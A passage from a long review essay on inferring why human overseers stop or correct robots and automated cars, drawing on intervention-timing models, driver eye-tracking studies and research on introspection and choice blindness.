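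Removing one object at a time also fails when a driver has two sufficient reasons to stop. In an example from the paper, a driver stops behind another car at a red light. The driver would still stop if the car were removed, so the method misses the car. It can't identify the light either, because it considers only vehicles and pedestrians. In another case, a driver who was planning to turn right stopped for one car, but the network had to infer the plan from the video, did so incorrectly, and chose a pickup truck as the cause.

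Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, use a similar test to train robots. Despite the name, it involves no human gaze. They start with a policy that has already learned from demonstrations, blur a region S of the image, and measure how much worse the policy becomes at predicting the human's action:

r(S) = L_action(image with S blurred) − L_action(original image)

A large r(S) means the policy was relying on that region. A second network learns to predict r(S) from the unaltered image. The policy then trains further, with an added penalty when its attention differs from those predictions.

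They tried this on four high-precision tasks, such as pushing a 4.6-millimetre hose into a 5-millimetre opening. The average success rate rose from 77.0% to 91.5%, with 50 trials per task for each version. People had marked the relevant regions for the evaluation, and the share of the policy's attention on those regions rose from 16.3% to 35.7%.

On two of the tasks, ActGaze succeeded in 87.5% of trials, compared with 55.0% and 62.5% for methods that learned from an object detector's boxes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such boxes are too coarse, and that the important region moves during the task, for example from the hose to the opening. The same criticism applies to AutoFocus-IL, which relies on the same detector. ActGaze helped less when the surroundings changed. When the researchers scattered extra pieces around a LEGO task, it succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and the original policy succeeded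 in 13, a difference that could be chance. Under a strong lamp, each succeeded 11 times.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the first policy's knowledge and biases, and that repeating it may not remove them. On the LEGO task, one round raised the success rate from 78% to 90%, and three more rounds added only two percentage points. They also warn that blurring creates images unlike those the policy trained on, so r(S) estimates relevance but doesn't prove a causal effect.

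Inherited bias is a serious problem if the policy has already learned the wrong cause. De Haan's network A, for example, brakes when the dashboard light is on. Blurring the light would make its predictions much worse, while blurring the pedestrian would hardly affect them, so ActGaze would direct even more of the network's attention to the light. The warehouse sign would pass the same test, because hiding it would cut the predicted chance of a stop from 40% to 2.5%.

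The test is more useful for diagnosis, because it can show engineers that an agent relies on something it shouldn't. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random parts of a robot's view to find the regions that most affect its action, then calculate what share of those regions lie in the irrelevant background. They report that this share predicts how well the robot copes with new conditions. An engineer who found that the warehouse robot was stopping for signs might well doubt that the overseer had stopped it for that reason. But if the overseer had responded to a horn, the test wouldn't show it.

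### Modelling the decision to intervene

The log already contains the timing of each intervention, and a good model of why overseers intervene when they do might recover some of their reasons. In MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the decision to intervene depends partly on what overseers expect the robot to do, because they must decide before they see its next move. MILE therefore trains two networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the overseer's idea of that policy.

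With MILE, a real robot arm learned to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, reaching 80% success after four training rounds of three attempts each. MILE also predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network in a study with ten people. But it assumes people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and it considers only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that it therefore ignores how events unfold, whereas a real overseer may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control.

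Recent evidence suggests that this history matters. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 time steps in all. They separately trained a function V* that estimates how close the robot is to success, and measured progress over the last k steps as

progress = V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}).

The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened, but progress had usually stalled or reversed before a takeover. For example, someone may let a robot fumble a grasp several times before taking over, even though the last fumble is no worse than the first.

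The researchers then used each explanation to predict interventions in data they had set aside:

| Prediction rule | Interventions caught | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the actual rate of interventions | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's action is poor | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Progress has stalled | 60.6% | 17.5% |

Stalled progress is the better explanation, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong, so it is a weak guide to any single intervention. The study's design may also have favoured this explanation. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If participants were instructed to do this, the instruction partly accounts for the finding.

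People's corrections were also a poor guide to what they wanted. In 30.1% of the stretches when a person controlled the robot, it ended up further from success than when the stretch began.

Overseers also take a robot's track record into account. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it tried to put 64 shapes into holes of the matching colour. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the rest. The researchers also varied the robot's legibility, meaning how early its movement showed which hole it was heading for.

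The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later, but people corrected it sooner. When the movements were legible, people first corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.8 seconds. The gap was similar for short, direct movements. People also made more needless corrections to the competent robot, interrupting 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent robot. They let more failures pass with the incompetent robot, 11.3% compared with 2.8% for the competent one.

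Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness may have contributed too, since the incompetent robot needed correcting in three trials out of four. Each combination of competence and legibility had only ten participants, and the analysis of timing treated every correction as independent, which overstates the certainty of its results.

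The same mistake may therefore lead to an intervention with one robot and not with another. A model could account for this if the log includes the robot's earlier successes and failures. A model given only the current state might attribute the difference to an irrelevant feature of the scene.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) work backwards from the moment of a correction to the person's goal. They used 3,585 corrections that 120 people had made in the same block-placing task. First, they trained a model to predict when someone would step in, based on seven features of the robot's movement, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. Then they applied Bayes' rule:

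P(goal | timing, path) ∝ P(timing | goal, path),

which assumes that every goal is equally likely at the outset. Suppose a robot is moving smoothly towards the red hole when someone grabs it. The red hole is then probably not the goal, because few people would interrupt a robot that was heading for the right place.

Timing helped most at the start of a correction. Combining it with where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first pushed it gave a better estimate of the goal than timing or those physical cues alone. This advantage disappeared when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because the release point already revealed the goal.

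Models like these can suggest that someone intervened because the robot was stuck, straying from its path or heading for the wrong hole. These explanations all concern the robot's own behaviour, and Wang and colleagues accept that their features may miss other reasons for a correction. The warehouse robot was driving normally each time the horn sounded, so nothing in its movement would set those approaches apart.

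### Detecting that an explanation is missing

A robot may at least be able to tell that none of its explanations fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things that people might care about does not include distance from the table. An ordinary learner would pick the least bad explanation on its list. Their method also estimates how good that explanation is, using the model

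P(correction | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C_θ).

Here θ is a hypothesis about what the person wants, C_θ is the cost of the corrected movement if θ is true, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour fits θ. If β is low for every θ, the list of hypotheses is probably incomplete.

In the warehouse, this could alert engineers that signs don't explain the stops well, since the overseer let the robot pass 120 signs and stopped it 20 times where there was no sign. But a careless overseer could produce the same pattern. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can misclassify a missing feature as noise in the person's behaviour, and that telling the two apart may take a lot more input. Even a correct alert would not identify the missing feature.

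Better analysis of the same log would not help. If a forklift horn and a colleague's shout would leave identical logs, an analyst can choose between them only by how likely each was beforehand. A vision-language model may use the fact that forklift drivers sound their horns at blind corners to guess correctly, but nothing in the log could confirm the guess.

Some hidden cues become visible later. The forklift may cross the camera's view a few seconds after the stop, so engineers should search the frames after an intervention as well as those before it. If the forklift turns away before it reaches the aisle, they would need a microphone on the robot or an account from the overseer to identify the cue.

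## Does gaze show what the overseer reacted to?

Gaze can explain an intervention only if the overseer looked at the cue before acting on it. Driving is a good test of whether people do this, because researchers have filmed drivers' eyes in the seconds around hundreds of takeovers.

Not all of those takeovers are relevant. In a system such as Tesla's Autopilot, the driver supervises constantly and usually decides when to take over, so researchers have to work out what cue prompted the decision. More automated cars handle all the driving under certain conditions, but as *When Context Dominates* (2026) explains, their drivers must be ready to intervene when the car issues a takeover request. In those cases the cue is the request, which the car can log.

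### Takeovers that drivers chose

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have filmed Tesla owners on ordinary journeys. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) modelled where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off on the highway, using 290 such occasions. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving, and fewer of them were related to driving. The most common were down or to the centre stack (the console between the front seats and the dashboard), and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. Glances at the road lasted about as long as in manual driving.

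*Visual attention and steering wheel control* describes a study of 16 Tesla owners, who looked down more from the moment they switched Autopilot on until they were about to switch it off. So their attention seems to have changed shortly before the takeover. They may have looked up, noticed something and reacted, or they may have already decided to take over, perhaps because their exit was coming up, and then looked up to do it safely.

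These results provide little evidence of what drivers reacted to. Morando and colleagues studied only non-critical takeovers, so many of the drivers may not have been reacting to anything on the road. The researchers also sorted glances by broad area, so a glance at a lorry pulling out and a glance at an empty lane would both count as looking at the road.

Drivers look at the road by default. In *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) had people alternate between steering a simulated car and letting it steer itself. In both cases, their eyes jumped to a point on the path ahead, followed it briefly as it approached, and jumped to another. They looked about 2.0 seconds ahead when steering and 2.2 seconds ahead when the car steered. So a driver who was looking at the road just before a takeover may have been reacting to something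 there, such as a pothole, or may have been looking there out of habit.

The largest recent collection of takeovers cannot show whether gaze reveals what a driver reacted to, because it has no recordings of drivers' eyes. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, each with video of the road and records of what the driver and car did.

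### When the researchers knew the cue

*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) provides a more direct test, because the researchers created the cue themselves. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) In a simulator, thirty people supervised a car that drove itself along a motorway. Twelve times per person, the automation switched off without a warning and turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees, which moved the car very slightly sideways. Drivers could see that the automation was off only if they checked a dashboard display. During one of their two drives, they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

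Drivers took back control after all 360 failures, even during the arrows task, when only 34% of their fixations in the preceding ten seconds had been on the road ahead and half had been on the area with the touchscreen. Louw and colleagues had told them to expect failures, so they probably succeeded more often than they would on a real road. But the result suggests that people can react to a movement they feel while looking at something else.

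After a failure, drivers looked more at the area containing the dashboard display and steering wheel. When they were doing the arrows task, this area's share of fixations rose from 9% in the ten seconds before the failure to 25% in the two seconds after it. Without the task, it rose from 19% to 33%. Drivers were probably checking whether the automation was still on. A gaze mask that included those two seconds would highlight the display, even though the display had not alerted them.

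Drivers took over faster on bends, where they could also see the car begin to point away from the direction of the road, than on straight sections (1.52 seconds on average, compared with 2.41). The visible cue seems to have helped, yet Louw and colleagues found no difference in eye movements between bends and straights. They caution that the arrows task affected gaze so strongly that it may have hidden smaller effects, and they too sorted gaze by broad area. At that level of detail, gaze did not show whether drivers had seen a cue or only felt one.

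Gaze was a better guide to how well people were supervising. The car strayed into a neighbouring lane 50 times, 35 of them during the arrows task, when drivers looked at the road less and took longer to react.

### When the car makes the request

Most of the other recent eye-tracking studies concern takeover requests. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) studied 30 Volvo employees in a car that seemed to drive itself on public roads in Gothenburg, while someone actually drove it from the back seat with a hidden steering wheel and pedals. The employees could read or use their phones until a tone and a dashboard message told them to take over.

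The employees' median share of gaze on the road was 41% while the car drove and 75% when they drove themselves. One second after the request, only 8% of gaze was on the road, because people were looking at the dashboard to read the message. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to normal.

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, gave 34 people eye-tracking glasses in a driving simulator. The participants had no other task and were supposed to keep their attention on the driving, so they were more like overseers than the Volvo employees were. But like the Volvo employees, they took over when the car told them to. The researchers divided the view into ten zones, then merged these into four: the windscreen, a tablet that displayed information about the automation, the speedometer and the central mirror.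 These four zones suited their question about how drivers divide their attention between the road and the car's displays, but would not distinguish a glance through the windscreen at roadworks from one at a field.

None of these studies covers professional safety drivers, who supervise test vehicles as a job, or remote operators, who supervise vehicles through cameras. Professionals may scan the road more systematically, or they may become bored after months of uneventful shifts. A remote operator's gaze should be easier to match to the vehicle's camera images, which the operator is looking at. Remote operators also can't feel the vehicle move, so they have fewer cues that gaze recordings can't capture.

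### What the Tempe recordings established

One professional safety driver's gaze did receive close scrutiny after a fatal crash. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat and take over in an emergency, and a camera in the car filmed the operator throughout the journey.

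The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, analysed the recording. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

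This is strong evidence that she was not watching the road when it mattered. The recording is much weaker evidence of what she was doing instead, because the camera did not show what she was looking at. Investigators learned from her phone records that she had been streaming a television show. According to a police report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018), she looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles and sometimes seemed to smirk or laugh while doing so.

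Her lawyers gave a different explanation in *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022). They said the phone near her right knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to monitor messages, while her personal phone was on the passenger seat playing a show that she was only listening to. They were arguing for their client, and she later pleaded guilty to a reduced charge. LAist still gave both accounts when it reported the plea. Both accounts are consistent with the same eye movements, so choosing between them depends on other evidence, such as where each phone was.

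The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it. She may have been reacting to the pedestrian, since she had looked up about a second before the impact, or to an alert that the car sounded 0.2 seconds before it. The pedestrian is the more likely cue, because 0.18 seconds is very little time to hear an alert and start turning the wheel. This inference relies on the timing of the alert as well as on where she was looking.

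The video of the road may also show less than the operator could see. The pedestrian appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than the video suggests. If a more attentive operator had spotted the pedestrian three seconds before the impact and braked, software that matched their gaze to the video would have recorded them as looking at darkness.

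### Attending without looking

Even a perfect eye tracker would miss covert attention, which shifts without the eyes moving. The psychologist Michael Posner and his colleagues demonstrated this in the 1970s with a cueing task. People kept their eyes on a central point while an arrow indicated which side a signal would probably appear on. The arrow was correct 80% of the time, and people responded after roughly 245 milliseconds when it was correct and 305 when it was wrong. Since their eyes hadn't moved, the difference came from where they were attending.

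An overseer might likewise keep their eyes on a robot's gripper while attending to a doorway. But Posner's participants had to keep their eyes still, while an overseer can look at the doorway at any time. His experiment therefore shows that people can attend to something without looking at it, but not how often overseers do so.

Peripheral vision makes this problem worse, because people can recognise things well away from where they are looking. In 2001, Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs for 28 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to move their eyes to them, and asked whether each contained an animal. People were right 93.3% of the time when the photograph was straight ahead, 76.1% when it was 44.5 degrees to the side, and 60.5% at 70.5 degrees, compared with 50% for guessing.

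Those photographs were large. An overseer is unlikely to read a label that way, but could notice a person walking towards the robot and press the stop button without looking at the person.

### Looking without noticing

People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. It happens to experts too. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to one set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

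The object an overseer was looking at before a stop may have played no part in the decision. An overseer searching the floor for obstacles could look at a warning light without registering it, then stop the robot a moment later because of a noise. The gaze record would make the light look like the cue.

Gaze is also ambiguous when an overseer fails to act. Louw and colleagues cite a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues in which over a quarter of drivers crashed into a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it. These drivers may not have noticed the obstacle, or they may have seen it and expected the car to deal with it. An engineer who wanted to learn from a missed intervention would need to know which happened, because a driver who didn't notice the obstacle needs a better warning, while one who relied on the car needs to trust it less.

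### Cues that are heard, felt or remembered

When overseers react to a cue they can't see, such as a sound, they will still be looking at something, and it may be the place where they can find out more. In Pipkorn and colleagues' study, drivers who heard the tone of a takeover request looked at the dashboard for more information. In the warehouse, an overseer who hears a forklift horn will probably look towards the blind corner the forklift is approaching. If a yellow sign hangs at that corner, the gaze record will add to the evidence that the overseer reacted to the sign, even though they reacted to the horn.

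A cue that the overseer feels may have no location in the scene. The sideways movement in Louw and colleagues' simulator affected the whole car, so drivers had no object to look at and looked at the display and the road instead.

Remembered cues are probably common in driving. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, checked what happened in the minute after each of their Tesla and Cadillac takeovers. In the two largest groups for each make, the car moved onto an exit or a smaller road within that minute in 40% to 50% of cases. In the largest Cadillac group, this happened an average of 30 seconds after the takeover. Drivers in that group were going about 63 miles per hour when they took over, so at a steady speed the exit would have been about 850 metres away.

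Many of these drivers were probably acting on a plan. They may have been looking at a road sign, at the car ahead or at nothing in particular when they remembered that they needed to leave the highway. Yang and colleagues did not analyse gaze. They also do not report how often a car would reach an exit within a minute if the driver had not taken over, so some of the exits may be coincidental. Even so, a learner that searched for the cue in the camera images from just before these takeovers would often be searching in the wrong place.

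### A place but not a property

Even if the overseer looked at the cue and noticed it, the gaze record shows only where they looked. Someone who stops a robot while looking at a mug may have noticed that the mug was tilting, that it was cracked, or that it was the wrong mug. Each problem calls for a different rule, but the fixation is the same in all three cases.

In driving, the property is often the speed at which a gap is closing. Wang and Zhou measure this as looming:

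looming = closing speed / distance.

For a car 30 metres ahead, looming is 0.1 per second when the gap is closing at 3 metres per second and 0.3 per second when it is closing at 9 metres per second. A driver would probably look at the car ahead in both cases, but would be much more likely to brake in the second.

Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate what a human driver would have done before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the car ahead was looming more than it would have been with the simulated driver. This is a correlation, and drivers may have been responding to something else that goes with fast approaches. Still, looming is a specific property that engineers can investigate, and they can calculate it from the distance and speed data in the log. Gaze data could show whether the driver was watching the car ahead or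 a cyclist beside it.

### The delay between noticing and acting

To find the right fixation, engineers also need to know when the overseer noticed the cue. The log gives the time of the intervention, which comes later by an amount that varies. If the overseer noticed the cue between a and b seconds before the logged time, and each fixation lasts about f seconds, the number of candidate fixations is roughly

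(b − a) / f.

Mole and colleagues cite earlier research that found drivers follow each point on the road for around 0.4 seconds. Simple responses take about 0.25 seconds, and drivers in Louw and colleagues' experiment took over two seconds on average to take control on straight roads. If the delay between seeing something and responding could be anything from 0.25 to 2.25 seconds, the driver could have reacted to what they saw in any of about five fixations. Some of these may fall on the same object, which would make the cause easier to identify, but a driver checking mirrors and displays could look at several different things in that time.

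The logged time itself may be wrong. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, drivers began to act before the assistance system disengaged. Engineers who worked backwards from the disengagement would include glances made after the driver had reacted. They can avoid this by starting from the first movement of the pedal or steering wheel, if the log includes it.

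Better timing won't help if the overseer didn't notice the problem at a single moment. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over from a robot arm when its progress has stalled. An overseer who takes over after watching three failed grasps is reacting to all three, so the last fixation before the takeover is no more informative than the earlier ones.

### How well the defences hold up

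People who favour gaze recording can reply that attention and the eyes usually move together, and there is good evidence for this. In 1996, Heiner Deubel and Werner Schneider had people prepare to move their eyes to one position in a row of characters, and briefly showed a letter-like shape before the eyes moved. People identified the shape best when it appeared at the position they were about to look at, because their attention had already moved there.

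A fixation is a reasonable sign that the overseer was attending to that place, at least when their eyes jumped to it. The absence of a fixation is weaker evidence that they weren't attending to it, because attention can move without the eyes. In an emergency, the overseer may also press the stop button before their eyes reach the cue they are reacting to. Including gaze from just after the stop would catch some of these cases, but it would also pick up glances at the controls.

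Defenders can also point out that an eye tracker records continuously, so engineers don't have to rely on one fixation. They can average gaze over many interventions and compare it with gaze when the overseer didn't intervene. This should remove a lot of the noise, mostly cancelling out stray glances at a phone and the habit of watching the road ahead, which is just as common when the overseer doesn't intervene.

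However, averaging does not remove an error that occurs every time. Suppose the warehouse overseer looks at the blind corner just before 90 of the 100 stops for a horn, and on 270 of the 900 approaches without one. The overseer is then three times as likely to look at the corner before a stop (90% compared with 30%). The standard error of the 90% figure is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03,

or three percentage points. With 10,000 stops it would fall to 0.3 points. The engineers would be more certain than before that the corner mattered, and they would still know nothing about the horn. If the sign hung at the corner, they might be more certain about that too.

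Averaging also works only if the same cue comes up repeatedly, as when a robot keeps making one kind of mistake. It can't explain one-off stops, which may be the ones engineers most want to understand.

A more modest defence is that gaze can rule things out. If the overseer never looked at the sign, perhaps the sign wasn't the cue. How much this is worth depends on how often people react to such a thing without looking at it. Let p be the probability that the overseer would have looked at the sign if it was the cue, and q the probability that they would have looked at it anyway if it wasn't. When they didn't look, Bayes' rule gives

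new odds = old odds × (1 − p) / (1 − q).

Suppose the sign had a 50% chance beforehand of being the cue, and q is 30%. If people nearly always look at such a cue, so that p is 90%, the chance falls to 12.5% when the overseer didn't look at the sign. If peripheral vision is often enough and p is only 60%, it falls to 36%, which is hardly a reason to exclude the sign. These values are invented, and none of the takeover studies above measured p for overseers. Because of the same uncertainty, Saran and colleagues gave their gaze loss, CGL, no separate penalty for activity where nobody looked.

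Using gaze to rule out a cue should work best for cues that people have to look at directly, such as small print, a hairline crack or a number on a screen. It should also work when the overseer looked well away from the scene for a long time. In the Tempe recording, the operator looked down for five seconds, so it is very unlikely that she was studying the pedestrian during that time. The method works badly for large or moving things near the robot, such as people and forklifts, because an overseer can notice them without looking directly at them.

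## Do overseers know why they stepped in?

When a gaze record doesn't make clear which cue prompted an intervention, engineers can ask the overseer. The answer is only useful if overseers know why they act, and psychologists have disagreed for nearly half a century about whether people do. The main worry is that overseers will confabulate, which means giving made-up reasons that they themselves believe. Choosing honest overseers doesn't prevent this.

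### Choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against trusting people's explanations of their own judgements. They proposed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind those judgements. When asked for a reason, people work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement, and this feels to them like introspection.

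In one experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which was the best quality, and explained why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked about position, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers found this effect by accident, after trying and failing to vary how the garments smelled.

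People also blamed things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to how students rated the film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. An overseer who heard a horn around the time of a stop could likewise give the horn as a reason when it had no effect on the decision.

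Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested where such explanations come from. Women read a long job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They judged the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how each detail would influence a judgement. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

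| Judgement | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly reported what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate. For the other three judgements, the readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses much better than they matched the actual influences. If overseers explain their stops the same way, asking them yields little more than asking a vision-language model to guess the usual reason for such a stop.

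Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

### Defending the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual is confabulating. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

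Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned only afterwards. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations for swapped faces cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. Others still fitted the original choice, such as a remark about a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

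Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. It also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), shoppers noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the swaps.

Both experiments suggest that an overseer reviewing their interventions after a shift might confidently explain a stop they never made, if software had matched one of their stops to the wrong moment in the video.

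### What the critics say

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many such studies tested people's self-knowledge unfairly. A fair test would:

- ask people during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards
- ask about information that actually bore on the decision
- give people the same reminders they had when they decided
- avoid outside pressures, such as the wish to give an acceptable answer

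They think the stocking experiment fails the second of these. Suppose shoppers worked from left to right, comparing each pair with the one before and preferring the newer pair unless it seemed worse. They would end up with the right-most pair, and "quality" would accurately describe how they had decided. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and picks the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

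*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical argument that sceptics about introspection have confused a mental process with its causes, and that introspection concerns only the process.

These arguments work better as a defense of the shoppers than as a case for using stated reasons as training data. The four pairs of stockings are identical, so the label "better quality" would not help an agent predict which pair people choose, but position could. Similarly, an overseer who says a robot "looked unsafe" may be describing their thoughts correctly without identifying what made it look unsafe.

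Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could. A larger test by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, has since supported those findings. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

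The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned more if they judged the weights accurately, did worse than the person who made the choices, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films.

So people seem to know something about their reasons that others can't infer from their behaviour. But Morris and colleagues gave their participants a list of the attributes and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. An overseer has to think of the cue unaided and explain one stop rather than a pattern across 100 choices. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including people's own ratings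 of their insight. An employer therefore couldn't find the reliable overseers by asking people how well they know themselves.

Experienced overseers may be more like the professionals in Newell and Shanks's review than like shoppers. In one study they reviewed, the weights that 13 stockbrokers said they gave to different facts had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights they actually used. Doctors did better on an easier test. Ten months after making prescribing decisions, they looked at charts of 12 doctors' decision patterns, including their own, and picked the three that seemed most like theirs. About half of the doctors had their own chart among their three picks, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The doctors may therefore have known more about their decisions than they could easily put into numbers.

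### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

Choice blindness has held up fairly well in later experiments, but how often people detect a swap depends on the task and on when researchers ask. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), participants detected 19% of swaps at the time and 61% by the end, including those they reported only in retrospect.

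Some of the people who seemed to miss the swap may have noticed it and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) used pupil size as well as spoken reports to look for unreported detection, and concluded that many participants are not really "blind" to the swap. An overseer might also go along with an engineer's mistaken account of a stop to avoid an argument. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people still missed false feedback when the researchers had told them to look for it.

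Better questions may help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the swaps but had an expert interviewer guide some participants in describing their choice. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interview may have helped them remember which face they had chosen rather than why, so this is weaker evidence about reasons. A trained interviewer would also be too expensive for routine stops, but perhaps not for the most important ones.

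### When each side would trust an overseer

The two sides disagree more about how people arrive at accurate reports than about when to expect them. Nisbett and Wilson expect a report to be right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible and few other plausible causes were present. They also expect accuracy where people have learned explicit rules, and think it declines as time passes. Newell and Shanks generally put more trust in reports, provided the questions are prompt, relevant and well designed. Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask at once about what the person was attending to fits both views.

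A forklift horn is therefore a good case for asking overseers why they stepped in, because it is loud, it is an obvious reason to stop, and the warehouse may have a rule about it. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know things about their own attention that observers don't, although they warn that a vivid memory can mislead.

Both sides would be warier of an overseer's explanation if the stop had depended on context. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' study, people corrected a robot arm sooner because it was usually competent. Someone who does this would probably describe the arm's last movement, not its record over the previous hour. Nisbett and Wilson also think people overlook things that didn't happen, such as a robot not slowing down, and the effects of whatever they judged just before. After seeing a near miss, an overseer may stop the next robot for approaching a shelf at a normal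 speed and sincerely say it was going too fast.

### The Attune study

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) is the closest study of these problems in robot supervision. Its software is meant to help designers learn what draws a particular operator's attention before a fleet of robots goes into service. The software prompts operators to explain why they moved their eyes, not why they intervened.

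Twelve people with no experience of annotating gaze each watched eight minutes of recorded video showing two robots working at the same time in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. The screen showed three camera views of each robot, and an eye tracker took 60 readings per second. Participants could not stop or correct the robots. The researchers had them talk to the robots to stay engaged, and one participant said this made it harder to remember later why their gaze had shifted.

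Attune then chose which gaze shifts to ask about, using only the last five minutes, when people had settled into watching and their memories would be fresher. It divided this time into equal periods and took two shifts from each, one between the two robots and one between camera views of the same robot. A shift between views counted only if the person had looked at both views for at least 100 milliseconds each, which excluded places their eyes had only passed over. The software picked most of the shifts at random and a few because the person had spent a long time on the previous view.

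Each participant explained five to eight shifts without being given suggested answers. They could replay the video from five seconds before a shift to half a second after it, with their gaze drawn on the screen. They said why they had left one view and why they had gone to the other, and whether the shift was a reaction or a deliberate check. They also rated their confidence in the explanation and the clarity of their memory.

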